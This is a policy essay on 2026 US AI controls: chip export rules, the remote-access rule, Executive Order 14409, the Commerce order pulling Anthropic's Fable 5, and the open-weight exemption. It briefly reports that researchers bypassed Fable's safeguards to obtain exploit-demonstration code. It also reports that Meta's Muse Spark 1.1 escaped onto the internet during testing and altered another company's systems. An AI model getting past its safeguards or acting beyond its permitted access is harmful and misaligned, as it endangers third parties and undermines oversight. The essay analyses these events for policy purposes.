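The White House wants chip export controls to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation", yet it also promotes American open-weight models, which anyone in Beijing can download. These policies are consistent only if a country gains much less from having a model's weights than from having the compute to train the next one. Supporters of a pause make the same assumption when they argue that open weights would not defeat the pause.

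### Why a pause would work through compute

Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and enough electricity to run them, for weeks or months. The chips and their power supply are much harder to hide than a file of weights. According to the White House, America and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many critical parts of the process of making these chips. Officials can count chips, license their sale and look for the buildings that house them.

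Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can realistically sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Someone with a single server of eight H100s could run many published models and fine-tune some of them, but would need almost 1,000 years to complete that training run. A government could therefore enforce a halt on frontier training without restricting this person.

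Public weights complicate the design of a limit on training compute. If the limit counted only new operations, a laboratory could download a strong open model, continue training it with compute just under the threshold, and end up with a better model than the limit was meant to allow. Regulators would have to count the compute already spent on the weights a developer starts from. They would also have to lower the threshold as methods improved, since a more efficient run needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, is less of a problem because it would help laboratories catch up with the best existing models more than surpass them.

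Export controls alone can't enforce a pause, because they slow the country they target but leave American companies free to train any model. A pause would also require similar limits on those companies, which the Action Plan gives no agency the power to impose.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The administration's firmest use of this lever so far is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could use restricted American chips by renting time in data centres outside China. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent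 is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country.

Commerce also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that sellers there would divert the chips. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licensing requirement revives, on a smaller scale, an idea the administration rejected in 2025, when it objected that the diffusion rule insulted friendly countries by limiting their access to chips.

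The rule does not cover weights, so any effect it has on open models will come through the training of new ones. Suppose a Chinese developer releases an open model four months behind the frontier. If its successor takes six months to arrive, the model will be ten months behind by then. If a chip shortage doubles the wait to a year, it will be sixteen months behind. Other open developers might fill the gap, although those in China face the same rule.

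How much the rule slows Chinese training will also depend on how far Huawei's chips can replace American ones. Even if Huawei's chips cannot train a frontier model, they could help by handling users' requests, which are easier to spread across weaker chips than training is. That would free American chips for other work.

American licensing has little effect on chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. Washington can slow Chinese training, but only Beijing could halt it, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to build a chip supply outside American control. The controls also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down and Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown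 plan a Cold War script*.

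## 2026: closed frontier models held back, American open models exempted

While the US government was limiting the chips that reach China, it also began to intervene in how American companies offer their models. It first asked for cooperation, and ten days later it forced a company to withdraw its best models.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to show the government certain models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies led by the National Security Agency would write a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and a model that did well enough on it would count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer would then be asked to give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies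 that run critical infrastructure. Trump gave the agencies until 1 August to define a covered model.

An earlier, much tougher draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web reports, but the White House scrapped it in May. The final text expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, the law firm Pillsbury notes, so a developer could decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

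Biden's 2023 order required companies to report large training runs, including planned ones. The Congressional Research Service's list of the tasks in Trump's order includes no similar requirement, and the review starts once a model is finished.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

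The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, prompting the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

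Kimi is on that list, and a coding version of K2.7 came out under a permissive licence the same week. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a hosted model over an ability that people could get from a downloadable one, and the order would have failed the NTIA's test of marginal risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials may have worried more about what else the bypass could allow than about the demonstration.

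On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The order Trump had signed four weeks earlier did not require such approval.

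### Is using a model an export?

This was the first time the government had enforced an export control on access to an AI model. It used an "is informed" letter, which allows BIS to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

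The dispute is about the word "release". A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could answer that users can reveal a good deal of a model through distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code.

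Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face. He thinks export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. He points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

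An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the government's reading could extend export controls to many remote services they had never covered. Commerce lifted the directive without giving up that reading, so other developers have to plan for the possibility of receiving a similar one.

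### The August framework

On 4 August, White House officials went through the review framework with staff from the large technology companies. The text is not public, but *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with it. According to them, the government would examine the cybersecurity risks of the top products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exempt open-weight models.

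Reports differ on which open models are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering those made by American companies. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, interprets it as covering Chinese models too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and its coverage unclear, and calls it a de facto licensing system. MacCarthy likewise considers it "voluntary in name only", because any company that refuses to cooperate knows it may face export controls. That is a fair description for closed models, given what happened to Anthropic in June.

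### For and against the exemption

In the industry letter of 24 July, amid talk of restrictions in Washington, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and many other companies had asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Their argument depends on users switching to foreign models. If an American open model has to wait for the government and a Chinese one doesn't, businesses that want a model on their own servers can take the Chinese one. A simpler defence of the exemption is that open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so a review meant for the most dangerous models could reasonably begin with the closed ones.

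Some critics of open weights call these models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that cheap competition discourages investment in the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Supporters of a pause might welcome the claim, because if it were true, free models would slow frontier training somewhat without any law. But investors could also respond by spending more to widen the lead of frontier models, and a slowdown that depends on investor sentiment is a poor substitute for one that governments can verify.

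MacCarthy's best argument against the exemption is based on Meta's Muse Spark models. During cybersecurity testing, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that model from testing just because people will be able to download it.

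The exemption is harder to defend because an early check matters more for open models than for closed ones. If the government finds a problem with a closed model after allowing its release, it can have the model withdrawn the same evening, as it did in June. A bad test result can keep an open model from the public only before publication.

On AISI's estimate of how far open models lag in cyber abilities, one could match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. If open models are exempt because they are behind, the exemption ought to end when one of them reaches the level of ability that officials thought worth stopping in June. A threshold based on measured ability would end it automatically.

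Opponents of reviewing open models reply that testing their safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, but this understates how much easier it is with a downloaded copy. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, since that is the version officials need to worry about in an open release.

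### Controls after publication

Commerce could not have used the June letter against a model with published weights, because an export control "only works on something that lives in one place", as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* puts it. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the directive and marketed it by promising borderless access.

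The law is a further obstacle. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes widely disseminated software and, like a similar exception in sanctions law, protects free access to information. Even the Biden administration's diffusion rule exempted published weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed that rule from the regulations in November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, takes up the First Amendment question that commenters had raised with the NTIA. He considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

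Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. One candidate is the service that stores or runs the model. MacCarthy names the download site Hugging Face and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. A ban would probably keep most companies from using a forbidden model, but it would be less effective against a foreign intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group, which could keep a copy and run it on its own machines.

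How well this works depends on the size of the model. Beam, an open model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, storing them takes seven H100 chips. Most people would have to rent that hardware, and a cloud company could refuse to run the model if it knew what the customer was doing. Officials can't rely on a cloud company to block a small model that runs on a laptop.

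The November rule on remote access already uses another chokepoint, the supply of chips. The government or the companies can also restrict who queries the closed models that open developers learn from.

### Chinese open models

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the summer that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table". Officials had also discussed putting the developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October officials had listed none of these developers for distillation, and the government had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Listing a developer would cut it off from American technology but would not in itself forbid Americans to download its models.

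Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for purposes such as security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon. It also covers "derivative models", including those fine-tuned or distilled from a banned one. Neither was law when Zhou wrote. Both would give American vendors a reason to avoid Chinese models, but private users with no government customers could keep using them.

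Beijing could do more than Washington to stop these releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but he also asked for risk awareness and controllability. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing required Chinese companies to keep their models closed, they would stop releasing new weights but could keep training in private.

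### If open models depend on closed ones

American officials and companies often say that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier by distilling closed American models, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch.

There is good evidence that people attempt this. In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts and banned tens of thousands of related accounts. It also changed its service to limit how much of its models' reasoning users could extract. It said this cut the number of extractable reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem, by 90% to 99%. Zhou recounts these measures and notes that Sacks thought such defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

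The number of banned accounts doesn't show how far behind an open model would be without the stolen answers, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to stress the problem. Its new defences provide a rough test. If distillation is essential, open models trained after October should fall further behind, unless their developers switch to other American models that are easier to copy. Anthropic fears that they will, and has asked its competitors to adopt similar defences. The models released by early December don't settle this, because their developers could have collected the data months before.

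The effect of a one-sided American halt depends on how much the followers rely on copying. If they rely on it heavily, and the closed companies both stopped training and kept distillers out, the followers might not catch up on schedule. If they have strong research of their own, they would continue at close to their present speed.

American officials who emphasise copying weaken their own case against a pause, because if China depends on American models for its progress, it is less likely to race ahead as soon as America stops. On present evidence, it seems most likely that copying accounts for some of China's progress and that a pause would slow China without halting it, but nobody has measured how much of the progress comes from copying.

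### Why none of this stopped training

The June order shows how quickly the government can shut down a hosted model, but not that it can stop a company from building one. Export law applies when technology goes to a foreigner, and American researchers can train a model in an American data centre without exporting anything. So Anthropic could legally have started training a more powerful model while Fable was offline.

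The order's only restriction inside the company was to bar its foreign employees from accessing the two models. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very difficult for American laboratories to secure foreign talent. That might slow the laboratories down, but only as a side effect, and it would slow safety researchers just as much.

Anthropic complained that applying the Fable standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A long halt in deployment would reduce the revenue that pays for training. But a company with enough cash could keep its new models private and use them for its own research, including research on their successors. That is close to the situation that made Anthropic want the option of a pause. A government that restricted only release might therefore reduce public knowledge of the danger without reducing the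 danger itself.

Three bills before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would give the government firmer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The effect on open models depends largely on whether publishing weights would require such approval. Requiring it would close the gap left by the August exemption, while requiring approval only for hosted services would give developers a reason to publish the weights instead.

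The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes closest to a pause. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could apply to a model nobody outside the company has used, whether or not the developer plans to publish it. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and as of 4 December none of the three bills was law. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

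A law of this kind would still bind only companies within American reach. Trump and Xi had a chance to discuss a joint limit at their summit in Washington, which opened on 24 September. Hedlin wrote that day that many policymakers were thinking about AI safety. MacCarthy had hoped the two governments would begin with narrow, technical cooperation on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. No agreement to restrain AI appears to have become public since. Eight weeks after the summit opened, the United States tightened controls on the chips Chinese companies use for training.
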